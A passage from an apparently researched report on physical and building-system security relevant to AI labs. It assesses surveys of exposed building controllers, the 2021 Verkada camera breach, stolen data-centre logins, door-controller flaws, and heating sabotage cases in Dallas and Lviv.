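| Building management systems | 39,335 | 266 | 5,410 (14%) | 66,395 |

These four rows account for 15,115 of the 32,157 one-hop devices, so more than half are in categories Claroty doesn't itemize. The report also gives the number of "IoT" devices (small connected gadgets such as sensors) as 96,108 in one place and 2,150 in another. Its claim that 23% of IoT devices have flaws that attackers are known to have exploited is based on the smaller group, so it refers to about 500 devices.

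The main result for building management systems is the same in both sets of figures, with under 1% of devices directly exposed. The later table lists 369 such devices, or 0.6% of the larger total, while the earlier figures give 0.7%. The 14% of devices that are one hop away is a share of the smaller total, but the two most quoted weaknesses are measured against the larger one, in which 88% of devices communicated in insecure protocols and 40% ran outdated firmware, the built-in software that operates them.

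The 88% figure mostly reflects how buildings normally work rather than individual faults, because it counts any device that uses BACnet in its usual form as insecure, however carefully the owner has isolated it. It shows that an intruder who reached a controller would seldom need to break any further protection to give it commands, but it doesn't measure how easily an intruder could reach one. Only about 1% of the building management devices had a flaw known to have been exploited, compared with 14% of the industrial controllers in Claroty's sample.

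Claroty describes its method in two sentences, without saying how many facilities it studied or how it chose them. They are presumably customers, since the company's software takes inventories of such networks. Customers may be more careful than other operators, or may have bought the software because they had a problem. Claroty and TrendAI both gain from alarming results. TrendAI recommends its own products throughout its advice to operators, and Claroty's four recommendations closely match what it sells.

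### What an AI lab can take from the counts

Neither firm identifies the buildings that serve AI labs. TrendAI uses "AI era" for every data centre with a first permit from 2021 onwards, whether it is used to train models or store bank records. The large facilities in Claroty's report may well include some that labs use, but the report doesn't distinguish them from the others.

The counts are still useful together because they miss different controllers. A controller with its own internet line would show up in a search from outside but could be missing from an operator's inventory, as Google's device may have been. A controller behind another machine would appear only in a count from inside. Most of the devices TrendAI found used business internet connections from companies such as Verizon and Comcast, not data-centre networks. TrendAI took this as a sign that facilities teams install their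 own lines. In that case, it warns, "the firewalls protecting the servers do not protect the chillers." But ordinary offices and shops use the same providers and are a simpler explanation for most of the devices.

If Claroty's sample is at all typical, a lab that rents space in a large data centre should expect very few of the building's controllers to be on the open internet, but nearly one in five to communicate with something that connects to the internet. Internal divisions in the network would therefore matter more than the search for stray devices, though the search is easy and 993 exposed devices is not a negligible number. Much of the problem would also be the landlord's to fix.

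These routes lead towards the cooling and power systems. Neither firm looked for a route from those systems to the storage where a lab keeps its model weights, so the 18% figure is some evidence about the risk of sabotage but almost none about the risk of theft.

Neither Claroty nor TrendAI counted break-ins. Claroty's main example of an attack is a hacking group's own claim about backup power supplies. TrendAI found 17 probable decoys among its results and inferred that attackers were active nearby, but decoys are mainly evidence that defenders expect attackers. Better evidence comes from 2013, when a researcher at the security company Trend Micro put fake control systems online and recorded 39 attacks from 14 countries in 28 days, according to Dark Reading. Li and colleagues cite another vendor, Kaspersky, as reporting that 37.8% of computers used to control building systems had faced some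 kind of malicious attack as of 2019. That figure presumably includes ordinary viruses that weren't aimed at building systems.

A 2011 test that Moore helped with, and described to Dark Reading, is closer to a lab's position as a tenant than anything in the two surveys. The client was a brokerage firm inside a bank's office, in a building that both shared with others. The firm got its internet connection from the bank, and the building's owner managed the bank's connection. When the testers examined the brokerage's internal network, they found the building's equipment, including the system that controlled the outside doors, which had no password. Anyone who had taken over one employee's computer at the brokerage could have opened the doors from there.

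## Verkada, 2021: security cameras run from the cloud

In March 2021, hackers took over a support account at Verkada, a Californian company that sells internet-connected security cameras. The account gave them access to more than 150,000 cameras at customers' sites, including offices of the internet companies Cloudflare and Okta and, according to the hackers, buildings of the carmaker Tesla. A search for exposed devices, like TrendAI's, could easily have missed these cameras because they connected out to Verkada's platform. They also took their instructions from the platform, so anyone who controlled it could control the cameras.

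The main official account is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024), filed on a referral from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. No court tested its allegations, because Verkada settled. The most detailed numbers come from Verkada's *Summary* of its own investigation, last revised in May 2021.

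### One account for every customer

Verkada's customers watch their cameras through a website called Command. Verkada's support staff could also use Command, for example to correct a picture that was too dark, and they had a separate server for changing settings on many cameras at once. According to the complaint, Verkada failed to take proper precautions during an update of this server. The hackers got into the server over the internet, found administrators' credentials there, and used them to log in to Command's support pages, where they could act as a customer's user.

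Customers could do little to prevent this, and strong passwords did not help. In its *Security Update* (2021), a letter to customers dated 11 March, Verkada acknowledged that the credentials bypassed its authorization system, including two-factor login.

The attack took little skill. Tillie Kottmann, a member of the group, told the Associated Press that its members had found valid credentials online (O'Brien and Bajak, 2021, *Security camera hack exposes dangers of mass surveillance*). The group scanned the internet for known weaknesses and then looked for interesting organisations among the results. These are Kottmann's claims, but they fit Verkada's account, and they describe the opportunistic attackers of RAND's two lowest security levels.

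Verkada had also received warnings. In December 2020, another intruder had put malware on a different Verkada server and used it to attack other sites. Verkada learned of this only when Amazon, its cloud provider, told it more than two weeks later. A forensics firm then advised Verkada to stop sharing accounts and to improve its alerts, and in February 2021 a consultancy reported several critical gaps. The complaint alleges that Verkada had not closed the known gaps when the hackers broke in that March.

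Verkada didn't detect the hackers either. It learned of the breach when a news outlet asked for comment, after the hackers had told the press. Verkada then cut off the hackers' access within two hours. The hackers wanted to draw attention to mass surveillance, so they had a reason to reveal themselves. A spy would have kept quiet and could probably have watched for longer, though how much longer is unknown.

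### From 150,000 cameras to 97 customers

The two most quoted numbers measure different things. The support account could open more than 150,000 cameras, including the live feeds of all Verkada's customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Verkada Says Hackers Accessed Cameras of 95 Customers* (2021). Verkada reported that the hackers accessed video or images from 95 customers, a number it later corrected to 97.

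| Number | What it counts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over 150,000 | Cameras the hackers could have opened | Complaint |
| 4,530 | Cameras they may have seen pictures from, at most | Verkada |
| 97 | Customers whose video or images they accessed | Verkada |
| 25 | Cameras they sent commands to, at six customers | Verkada |
| 8 | Customers whose Wi-Fi credentials they accessed | Verkada |

Verkada describes its estimates as worst cases. It counted a camera if any data from it went to the hackers' browser, even a small preview image. This gave 4,530 cameras at 68 customers, or about 3% of the cameras the hackers could reach. The other 29 customers it counted had image files on the support server. Verkada assumed that the hackers had copied everything there, although the server held 12 gigabytes and sent out only 4.

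On the same worst-case basis, the hackers viewed each camera for an average of 11 minutes, with a median of four. The total would be about 830 hours of viewing in roughly two days, so they presumably had many previews open at once. Verkada could not determine how much live video they had watched because its logs had too little information.

The complaint cites Verkada's investigation and also alleges that the hackers accessed thousands of cameras, but some details differ. It alleges that they viewed some cameras for "upwards of 90 minutes", while Verkada puts the maximum at 90. It also lists password hashes (scrambled copies of passwords) among the stolen data, though Verkada found no evidence that anyone had reached the database that held them. Verkada's April *Security Update* (2021) reported that the security company Mandiant had reviewed the incident and that its findings were consistent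 with Verkada's. Verkada's law firm had hired Mandiant, so this check was only partly independent.

Besides footage, the hackers took customers' floor plans, maps of device locations, audio recordings, and the names and job titles of contacts, according to the complaint. Verkada adds that the hackers may have accessed data from eight customers' physical access control systems, including badge credentials. The Wi-Fi credentials could have remained useful after Verkada shut the hackers out, since a password works for anyone within range of the building until the customer changes it. Neither the complaint nor Verkada reports that anyone used the Wi-Fi credentials.

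### What the settlement required

In August 2024, Verkada agreed to pay a $2.95 million penalty over its marketing emails, the FTC announced. The company had sent more than 30 million in three years, without always offering a way to unsubscribe or honouring requests to stop. The headline of JD Supra's *Camera Company Will Pay $2.95 Million to Settle Security Claims* gives the impression that the payment was for the breach, and many readers will have thought so.

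To address the security failings, the settlement requires Verkada to run an information security programme with outside audits. According to JD Supra, Verkada must also introduce multi-factor login, test its systems every year, and certify its compliance to the FTC annually for twenty years. The company accepted the terms but told customers and the press, "We do not agree with the FTC's allegations" (Security Systems News, *Verkada reaches settlement with FTC*).

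In July 2021, after the breach, an outside assessor found a flaw in Command that let attackers retrieve other organisations' video without authorization, according to the complaint. A lab that uses such a service therefore depends on the supplier to keep customers' data separate as well as to keep outsiders out.

### Could the cameras have led into company networks?

A modern security camera is a small computer on the customer's premises. Kottmann told Bloomberg that the group had "root" access to the cameras, so it could run its own programs on them, and that this could in some instances let it move into customers' company networks. Within a week, the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that such movement had happened, writing in *Are the Security Cameras in Your Organization Safe from Cyber Attacks?* (2021) that the hackers had gone as far as "pivoting into separate corporate networks"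 of some customers.

Verkada's investigation does not support that. The commands sent to the 25 cameras were basic ones for getting information about a device and its connection, and Verkada found no sign of lateral movement. But Verkada could see its own platform and devices much better than its customers' networks, so the statements of two customers are valuable.

Cloudflare had Verkada cameras in five offices, and the hackers ran commands on some of them. *About the March 8 & 9, 2021 Verkada camera hack* (Graham-Cumming, 2021) is the company's account, written by its chief technology officer at the time. Most of the camera connections recorded by Cloudflare's network monitoring were attempts to find out the cameras' own internet address. The hackers also tried Cloudflare's main website, an administration page that did not exist, and a customer's website. They seem to have looked around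 for a few minutes without finding anything.

Graham-Cumming accepted that the hackers had controlled a machine inside the corporate network, but argued that this gave them no more than a connection to the office Wi-Fi would have. Cloudflare uses a design called zero trust, in which a machine gains no privileges from being in the office. Each application checks the user's identity, which staff must prove with a physical key. He wrote that "the outcome could have been different" under the older "castle-and-moat" design, in which the network trusts anything already inside it. This concession supports Kottmann's general point, but not the claim that anyone had moved into a customer's network.

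He also dismissed a suggestion on Twitter that the hackers might have reached the chief executive's laptop. One of his reasons was that the pandemic had emptied the San Francisco office, which was true but a matter of luck. The better reason was that someone who took over the laptop would still have needed the physical key.

According to Bradbury (2021), in *A CSO’s perspective on the recent Verkada cyber attack*, Okta segments its network by putting devices that outside companies manage on an isolated network, with controls meant to stop them from connecting to any other part of Okta's network. Under this arrangement, an intruder who takes over a camera can attack other devices on the isolated network but has no route to an employee's laptop or a file server.

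One of the hackers claimed on Twitter to have had root access inside Okta's corporate network. Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, replied that Verkada's support tools included a command prompt as a standard feature, and the logs showed nobody had used it on Okta's cameras. The hackers had spent eight minutes downloading six recordings from five cameras.

If so, they never tested Okta's segmentation. They barely tested Cloudflare's defences either, since a few web requests don't amount to a determined attempt to get in. Both companies sell access-control products, and both presented the incident as a success for zero trust. Cloudflare's evidence is somewhat stronger because it had its own record of what the cameras did, while Okta relied on Verkada's logs for its claim that no commands had run. The designs should work as described, but this incident is weak evidence of how well they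 would resist a skilled intruder with months to work.

### A ransomware group and a webcam

Criminals did use a camera to attack its owner's servers in a case that the security consultancy S-RM handled. S-RM's *Camera off* (2025) describes an attack by the ransomware group Akira, which encrypts victims' files and demands payment to restore them. The group entered the unnamed organisation's network through a remote access system, not a camera. It copied data out and then tried to run its ransomware on a server, but the security software there quarantined the file.

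Akira had earlier surveyed the network and found webcams and a fingerprint scanner. It took over a webcam that had known flaws and no security software, then ran the ransomware from it to encrypt files on other machines across the network. S-RM doubts that the webcam had enough storage for security software. Nobody was monitoring the webcam's traffic, so the victim's staff did not notice.

This is one firm's account of one incident, but S-RM investigated it directly and explains each step. The webcam let the group work where the victim's defences could not detect it. Segmentation like Okta's, which S-RM also recommends, would probably have prevented this part of the attack, because servers and laptops could not have reached the webcam, and the webcam could not have reached the files. Segmentation would not have stopped the data theft, which the group finished before it used the webcam. For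 an AI lab, the theft would usually be the worse loss.

Fadilpašić (2026) reported in October, in *Hackers are breaking into company networks via hacked CCTV camera software*, that intruders were also entering company networks through the software that manages their cameras.

### Intelligence services

State services have mostly targeted cameras for their footage. NSA's *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (2025), a joint advisory published in May 2025 by agencies from the United States and ten other countries, attributes a large campaign against internet-connected cameras to a unit of Russian military intelligence. The unit "likely" used private cameras near border crossings, military sites and rail stations to follow aid shipments into Ukraine, and it also watched municipal traffic cameras. In a sample of over 10,000 targeted cameras, 81% of the attempts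 were in Ukraine and nearly all the others were in neighbouring countries. The advisory does not say how many attempts succeeded. Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV (2025), added that the unit was possibly trying to enable sabotage and military strikes.

The Dutch intelligence services, AIVD and MIVD, described the practice as systematic in July 2026. Their *Russische statelijke actoren compromitteren IP-camera's in Europa voor militaire doeleinden* (2026) reported that at least one Russian service spied through cameras in the Netherlands, other EU and NATO countries and Ukraine, and analysed the images automatically. Only a small number of the cameras were along Dutch military routes, according to NL Times' *Dutch spy agencies* (2026). Automation may matter more than the number of cameras, because thousands of hours of footage are of little use if a person has to watch them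 all.

In June 2025, an Iranian ballistic missile hit the Weizmann Institute of Science, a research institution in Israel. Yossi Karadi, the head of Israel's cyber directorate, said in a speech that Iran had taken control of a street camera facing the building just before the strike (The Jerusalem Post, 2025). He also said that Iran had used parking and road cameras to track prominent Israelis. Karadi is an official describing an enemy's actions, and the newspaper's account includes no technical evidence. If he is right about the institute, its security team may have had no control over the camera because it was on the street.

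Israel reportedly did something similar on a larger scale. It had monitored nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years before the air strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarized in CTech's *Hacked Tehran traffic cameras fed Israeli intelligence before strike on Khamenei*. One camera near his compound showed where bodyguards and drivers parked, when they arrived and whom they escorted. Lawfare notes that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and that intelligence from mobile phone networks also helped confirm the meeting where the strike killed him.

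Peter W. Singer, a military researcher at the think tank New America, told Wired why cameras appeal to attackers: "The adversary's already done the work for you" (quoted in ASIS International's *Nation-States Use Compromised Surveillance Cameras for Targeting, Report Says*). Someone else has bought the cameras, put them in useful places and kept them running.

Hackers also appear to have reached security cameras through the cloud in wartime, as the Verkada hackers did. In October 2026, Ukraine's computer emergency response team warned that intruders had taken over cameras made by Dahua, a Chinese manufacturer, apparently through a remote-viewing service that can reach cameras behind a firewall. *Ukraine warns hackers are exploiting Chinese-made Dahua surveillance cameras* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that the team did not say who was responsible or how many devices had been taken over. Unlike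 the Verkada hackers, these intruders seem to have attacked cameras one at a time, through weak passwords or old flaws, so the owners could have done more to stop them.

### What a camera shows in a research office

Cloudflare and Okta had placed their cameras at entrances, and Cloudflare also had some in main corridors, so the recordings the hackers took show little more than lobbies and doorways. Cloudflare normally deletes video after 30 days, which limits how much footage hackers can steal. Its stolen recordings were eight months old and still existed only because the company had kept them to investigate a theft.

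Cameras on a research floor would reveal more. The complaint counts "anything visible therein" as part of the information in the footage, and gives medical records as an example. Some of the video available to the Verkada hackers was in 4K, in some cases with sound. At that resolution, a camera behind a desk might well capture legible code on a screen or a legible diagram on a whiteboard, depending on the distance and angle. Cameras could not capture a model's weights, but one clear picture of a whiteboard could reveal the essentials of its architecture.

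Cameras also record people's habits. Verkada's software let users search footage for a face or the colour of someone's clothes, and the hackers ran fifteen such searches at five organisations. An intruder could use such a tool to learn when a particular researcher arrives, where they sit and whom they meet, without watching hours of footage. That would help someone who wanted to recruit or threaten an employee.

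A few weeks of video from a loading bay would also show when guards change shifts, how long their patrols take and which visitors they let in without checking. This would help someone planning to enter the building, though it wouldn't give them access to a server.

A lab can prevent much of this by choosing where its cameras point and keeping them out of the most protected rooms. It still needs cameras at the entrances to see who comes in, and those cameras will also record the guards.

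## Badge, visitor and floor-plan records: data-centre operators and building suppliers

By September 2021, hackers had stolen logins for the customer websites of two of Asia's largest data-centre operators, GDS in Shanghai and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres (STT GDC) in Singapore. Customers used these sites to arrange deliveries, repairs and, by some accounts, building access. With the logins, the hackers could read a building's records and perhaps add to them.

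The theft became public in February 2023 through Bloomberg's *Hackers selling stolen data centre logins* and Resecurity's *Cyber Attacks on Data Center Organizations*. Resecurity, a security company, found the stolen data after one of its operatives went undercover in a hacking group in China. Its advisory doesn't name the two operators, but Bloomberg's article does. Bloomberg also reviewed hundreds of pages of Resecurity's documents and asked both operators and many of their customers about the claims.

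### Whose logins they were

GDS and STT GDC provide colocation: they rent out space where customers install and run their own servers. According to the documents Bloomberg saw, the hackers had logins for over 3,000 GDS users, including staff and customers, and over 1,000 at STT GDC. Resecurity's advisory puts the GDS figure at "over 2,000" records, and neither account explains the difference. The passwords were scrambled, but Resecurity unscrambled them easily.

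About 2,000 customers were affected. The lists included 201 accounts at Alibaba, 99 at Amazon, 32 at Microsoft, 16 at Baidu and four at Apple, and logins for staff of ByteDance and Tencent. Several of these companies develop AI models, but neither report suggests that they kept model weights in the buildings. Some customers told Resecurity they used the sites for disaster recovery or regional operations. The number of accounts matters less than it seems to, because one working login was enough to get into a company's account, according to Resecurity's chief executive, Gene Yoo.

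### What the websites controlled

The operators and their customers disagreed about how much the websites could do. Executives at four large US companies on the list told Bloomberg anonymously that the sites control physical access to the equipment. GDS described its site as a modest tool for service requests, delivery schedules and maintenance reports. Resecurity saw functions for access permission, moving equipment in or out, and "remote hands", a service in which the data centre's staff work on a customer's servers when asked.

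These descriptions may all be accurate. GDS added that requests "typically require offline follow up and confirmation", so a hacker could have submitted a request and still been refused when an employee contacted the real customer. The protection depends on how reliably staff make that check. The word "typically" allows for exceptions, and GDS did not say how many there were.

The hackers also took over an internal email account that one operator used to register visitors. According to the documents, they had logins for GDS's network of more than 30,000 surveillance cameras, most with very simple passwords. GDS did not answer Bloomberg's question about the cameras. Resecurity got the camera list from one of the hackers, and neither Resecurity nor Bloomberg reported that anyone had watched the footage. A heading in DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, said the cameras had been "compromised",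 which goes further than the evidence. If the cameras were on an isolated network, the passwords alone would have been of little use to an outsider.

### What the operators conceded and denied

Both operators told Bloomberg that they had investigated promptly and that the stolen logins posed no risk to customers' IT systems or data, but they differed on almost everything else.

| Question | GDS | STT GDC |
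| --- | --- | --- |
| Did hackers breach the website in 2021? | Yes, through a flaw that GDS fixed that year | No; the logins were "a partial and outdated list" |
| What was the website connected to? | Non-critical service functions | No other corporate system or critical infrastructure |
| What happened in January 2023? | GDS blocked new attacks; one customer had kept a former employee's old password | Warnings about websites in India and Thailand, but no data loss or impact |

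In January 2023, Resecurity's operative asked the hackers to prove that the logins still worked, and they sent screenshots from inside five customers' accounts. Only one of the accounts was at GDS, and it belonged to the China Foreign Exchange Trade System, which runs China's main platform for trading currency and debt. That fits GDS's admission about a single customer. GDS denied only that there had been a new break-in "due to our system vulnerability", which doesn't rule out someone logging in with an old password that still worked.

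The other four accounts were at STT GDC and belonged to Indian organisations, including the National Internet Exchange of India. STT GDC said it had observed no unauthorized access, which is hard to reconcile with these screenshots, though the statement may have referred only to 2021. The screenshots came from the hackers, so they are weaker evidence than the operator's logs would be, but no logs are public.

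Both operators forced all customers to change their passwords in January 2023, some 16 months after Resecurity says it first warned them. Days later the hackers offered the data for sale at $175,000. They advertised it as useful for phishing, "access of cabinets" and remote hands orders, and claimed to have "used some targets" already. Nobody has confirmed that claim. Resecurity thought the hackers were probably trying to make money from the data before it lost its value, but it also considered it possible that state spies were posing as criminals. It could not link the hackers to any known group.

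Some customers told Resecurity that nobody had informed them of a leak, and the four US executives first heard of it from Bloomberg's reporters. An AI lab that rents space would likewise not know to replace stolen passwords unless its contract required the landlord to report such incidents quickly.

Most customers who commented said that their data had been safe. Tencent said this was because it manages its servers directly and the building's operators can't read what is on them. That is a good answer to an attack over the network, but Michael Henry, a former chief information officer of the US operator Digital Realty, worried that an attacker might physically reach a customer's servers and attach equipment or install malicious code. GDS and STT GDC had no sign that this had happened. Some large operators plan for it. Google (2024) describes modelling scenarios in which the attacker "already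 has legitimate access to the data center floor".

### Johnson Controls and the government's floor plans

A company that equips buildings may hold records about thousands of them. Johnson Controls makes fire, heating, cooling and security equipment, including the building management system Metasys. In September 2023 a ransomware attack disrupted its internal computers. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, cited a report that the Dark Angels gang had taken credit and demanded $51 million.

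The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was a Johnson Controls customer. *DHS investigating whether floor plans and other security information were exposed* (Alvarez and Lyngaas, CNN, 2023) quoted an internal memo saying that the company held sensitive contracts that "depict the physical security of many DHS facilities". The memo told officials to assume that floor plans were on the company's servers. It did not establish that the hackers had taken them, and it said the department did not know the full extent of the impact. Johnson Controls declined to tell CNN what DHS data it stored.

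Johnson Controls has since confirmed part of the story in a securities filing, which the trade publication Facilities Dive summarized. The company said that the intruders had stolen data as well as deploying ransomware, and that the attack had cost it $27 million by the end of 2023. It had seen no evidence that the attack had affected Metasys or its other digital products. According to the company's *Notice of Data Breach* (2025), a letter to people whose personal information the intruders took, the intruders had access from 1 February to 30 September 2023, and the company became aware of the incident on 24 September. They therefore had nearly eight months to look through files before anyone noticed, and kept some access for six days afterwards.

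Neither the filing, as summarized, nor the letter mentions floor plans. The victim has admitted that data was stolen, but the theft of floor plans remains a concern that officials raised in the first week. The concern was reasonable, because eight months is ample time to find them. If the hackers did copy them, DHS could not fix the problem as GDS did, because an operator can cancel 2,000 customers' passwords in a day, but a floor plan stays accurate until the building is altered.

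### What the records tell an outsider

Suppose a lab rents a locked cage in a data centre and a technician is due to replace a failed part. The service ticket shows which equipment is faulty and when someone will open the cage. The visitor registration lists the technician, their employer and the employee who will meet them. The access list shows who else may enter and through which doors, and the door log shows when those people usually come and go. A floor plan shows where the cage is.

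This information replaces weeks of watching the building and identifies people to deceive or bribe, though it doesn't provide physical access. Resecurity pointed out that visitor records could reveal exactly which of a customer's employees are responsible for its equipment, and that even logins with passwords that no longer work would help someone write convincing emails to them.

An intruder who can change the records has a much more serious advantage than one who can only read them. A guard at the front desk can usually judge a visitor only by the list on the screen. If a false name is on that list, the guard who lets the visitor in is following the rules. The offline check at GDS matters so much because it doesn't depend on the computer being right. For the same reason, some sites also require an escort or a second person to be present.

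An intruder who could edit the user list of a physical access control system could activate a badge for someone who should not have one. The intruder may not even need to edit the list if the door controllers accept commands without authentication.

### Weaknesses in door controllers

In July 2017, according to Sophos News' *Knock, knock* (2018), the Google engineer David Tomaschik found that door controllers at Google's offices did not properly protect the messages they exchanged. Anyone on the same network could have unlocked doors or stopped employees from opening them. Software House, which belongs to Johnson Controls, made the controllers.

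This was a researcher's demonstration, and there is no evidence that anyone else had done it. 9to5Google's *Google campus doors hacked, allowed unauthorized entry* notes that the false openings left no trace in the security logs, so there might be no evidence even if someone had. Investigators relying on a door log to show who was in a room would have seen nothing unusual.

Software House released a corrected version in February 2018, but the existing door modules did not have enough memory to run it, so customers had to buy new ones. Google meanwhile segmented its network to separate the controllers from other machines. Segmentation is probably the most useful measure for an owner who can't replace every controller at once, because the attack required access to the controllers' network.

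More recent equipment has had similar flaws. In January 2026, researchers at the consultancy SEC Consult published more than 20 flaws in an access control system made by the Swiss company dormakaba. Large European companies use the system, including energy providers and airport operators, according to Stockenreitner and Schober's *Hands-Free Lockpicking*. The flaws could have let an attacker unlock doors or obtain entry PINs. dormakaba spent a year and a half producing patches and guidance, and worked with major customers to secure their systems.

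The company told SecurityWeek that a few thousand customers were potentially affected and that it knew of no exploitation (*Access System Flaws Enabled Hackers to Unlock Doors at Major European Firms*). It also argued that an attacker would first need access to the customer's network or hardware. That was true of most installations, but SEC Consult had found a few dozen vulnerable systems exposed directly to the internet.

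In 2020 the security company SonicWall reported tens of thousands of attempts a day to infect Linear eMerge E3 door controllers, which banks, shops and medical sites use, among others. According to SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Linear eMerge Access Controllers Exploited in the Wild*, the criminals wanted to use the controllers to flood other computers with traffic. They apparently had no interest in opening doors. More than 2,300 potentially affected controllers were on the internet, where attackers could reach them. Neither figure counts controllers that were actually taken over.

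Attackers who infected one of these controllers could run any command on it, so they could presumably have interfered with the doors as well. The researcher Gjoko Krstic had presented the flaw almost a year before SonicWall's report. He complained that the manufacturer, Nortek, refused to communicate with his company, while Nortek maintained that it had fixed the problem. In March 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory on the product, in which the manufacturer encouraged owners to upgrade. On 25 March, four years after SonicWall reported the attacks, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be exploited, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2024).

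### Has anyone used a hacked badge system to walk in?

No source consulted describes anyone getting into a guarded office or data centre by hacking its badge system. Such an entry could have gone unreported, since the victim may have no duty to disclose it and, at a site with controllers like Google's, might never find out.

Burglars have defeated electronic hotel locks. A Wired story, republished by Pocket, describes thefts in Arizona that left no sign of forced entry, after a researcher published a flaw in a common make of keycard lock. But hotel corridors are open to any guest, and those locks were not part of a badge system with guards and a central server.

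The closest case involving a protected site comes from the port of Antwerp. In September 2020 a bribed clerk at a container terminal put malware on a work computer, giving a Dutch hacker who worked with cocaine smugglers access to the terminal's systems. An appeals court in Amsterdam sentenced him to seven years in prison in January 2026, and he has appealed again, according to The Record's *Dutch court sentences hacker who used port systems to smuggle cocaine*. His group stole and shared camera locations, staff photographs and terminal layouts. In intercepted messages he boasted of "total control", including the ability to issue access passes.

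That boast is an attacker's claim. *Inside Job* (2023), by the international investigative reporting network OCCRP, shows that he viewed pages about staff passes and tried to copy employees' badges. "Think we will soon be able to create a card ourselves," he wrote to his partners. It is not known whether he ever did. Ken Munro, a security consultant who reviewed the details for OCCRP, called the hack "pretty low skill work" that should have set off plenty of alerts. The hacker was nevertheless active in the system for seven months.

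The smugglers had less need of a badge because false paperwork could also get them a container. In Rotterdam, before the Antwerp hack, the same man had forged transport orders so that the smugglers' own driver could collect a container as if the importer had sent him. The authorities intercepted both shipments for which the court convicted him. But European police believe that this type of fraud, in which a driver presents a stolen release code, has helped traffickers bring at least 200 tonnes of cocaine through the two ports since 2018. Smugglers previously had to send people into the port to break into containers, and some of those people hid in another container for days.

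Unlike data centres, ports have thousands of unfamiliar drivers coming in for legitimate reasons, so a stranger with the right code attracts little attention. Up to 10,000 people at a single shipping company could see the codes, and Rotterdam's seaport police chief, Jan Janse, told OCCRP that criminals mostly get them by bribing or threatening employees. Port authorities and shipping companies are now trying to reduce the number of people with access to the codes.

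## Tampering with heating and refrigeration: Dallas 2009, Lviv 2024, European supermarkets 2026

A saboteur may be able to cause damage just by changing a temperature setting. In January 2024, hackers interfered with a heating company's controllers in Lviv, Ukraine, and residents went without heat for almost two days in freezing weather. In October 2026, hackers changed the defrost settings of refrigeration equipment at about 700 French sites, ruining large amounts of food and starting at least 15 fires. In Dallas in 2009, a security guard took over the computer that ran a surgery centre's heating and cooling, although there is no public evidence that he changed the temperature.

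None of these victims was a data centre. The two later cases are still much better evidence about sabotage than the counts of exposed devices, because the attackers changed the settings and officials confirmed the damage.

### A night guard in Dallas

Jesse William McGraw worked the night shift as a contract guard at the North Central Medical Plaza, a building of medical offices and surgery centres. He broke into more than 14 of its computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Arlington Security Guard, Who Hacked Into Hospital’s Computer System, Pleads Guilty* (2010). One, in a locked room, controlled the heating, ventilation and air conditioning on two floors used by a surgery centre. Staff used another, at a nurses' station, to look up medical records. McGraw pleaded guilty, so the evidence for the break-in is stronger than in most cases that rest on a company's own account.

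On the night of 12 February 2009, McGraw got past the physical security of the locked room, and by about 1:20 a.m. he was using the heating and cooling computer. In mid-April he connected to it remotely five times in two days. He had installed a program on the building's computers that gave remote access to anyone with his account name and password, and had removed antivirus software from some of them. An insider with a few minutes at a keyboard could therefore have let in people who had never been near the building. Guards can be outside a locked room at one in the morning without attracting much attention. They also start out behind many of a facility's defences, as does an AI agent that runs inside it.

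McGraw seems to have had little interest in the building's temperature. He led a hacking group called the Electronik Tribulation Army and admitted that he meant to use the building's computers to flood rival groups' websites with traffic, a purpose for which the heating and cooling computer was presumably no different from the others.

Prosecutors stressed that he knew the controls could change the building's temperature, and that a change could have harmed vulnerable patients or spoiled drugs. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Security Guard, Who Hacked Into Hospital’s Computer System, Is Sentenced* (2011) reports neither a changed setting nor an injured patient. It also leaves out the department's 2010 statement that he would have had to get around further security measures to alter medical records, which makes altering them sound easier.

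McGraw largely gave himself away by posting pictures of the compromised heating and cooling system online, along with videos of himself breaking into a computer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts Arlington Security Guard for Hacking* (2009) describes these posts but does not identify who alerted investigators. McGraw had been urging other hackers to join a large attack on websites on 4 July 2009, and had given his employer a week's notice, with 3 July as his last day. His arrest in late June prevented him from taking part in the attack.

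The clinic's IT staff found and repaired the compromised computers when he was arrested, more than four months after he first used the one in the locked room. If he had posted nothing, he might well have still had remote access after his job ended.

In March 2011, a federal judge sentenced him to 110 months in prison on each of two counts of transmitting malicious code, to be served concurrently. The maximum was ten years per count. Dark Reading's *Hospital Hacker 'GhostExodus' Sentenced To 9 Years* reports that he also had to pay $31,881.75 to the affected medical groups and spend three years under supervision after his release. The sentence was severe for an attack with modest known costs. The judge explained that people who commit computer crimes need to understand how devastating the consequences could be.

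### Two days without heat in Lviv

Many apartment buildings in Lviv have no boilers and get hot water piped from a municipal company, Lvivteploenergo. On 22 January 2024, malware interfered with controllers that the company used to regulate this water. Dragos, an American industrial security company, discovered the malware that April, named it FrostyGoop and published its analysis in July.

According to WIRED's *How Russia-Linked Malware Cut Heat to 600 Ukrainian Buildings in Deep Winter* (2024), the intruders entered the company's network through a vulnerable router in April 2023, nine months before the attack. BTW Media, summarizing the same research, wrote that they "may have" got in that early, and that they kept returning over the following months. Nobody appears to have removed them before the attack.

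WIRED reported that the FrostyGoop malware altered temperature readings, and the control systems responded by cooling the water in the buildings' pipes. The systems were working as designed, but with false readings. FrostyGoop communicated with the controllers over Modbus, a protocol with no authentication. MITRE ATT&CK's *FrostyGoop Incident* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, describes the malware's commands as legitimate.

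SecurityWeek's *FrostyGoop ICS Malware Left Ukrainian City’s Residents Without Heating* quotes Dragos as saying that it took almost two days to fix the problem. None of these accounts explains what the company's engineers did during that time or whether they could have run the heating manually.

Ukraine's security service, the SBU, confirmed the attack and named the company, but described much milder effects. It told The Record that more than 600 "households" had lost heating and hot water and that the consequences were "quickly neutralized". Dragos counted 600 apartment buildings, whereas 600 households would be perhaps 1,500 people.

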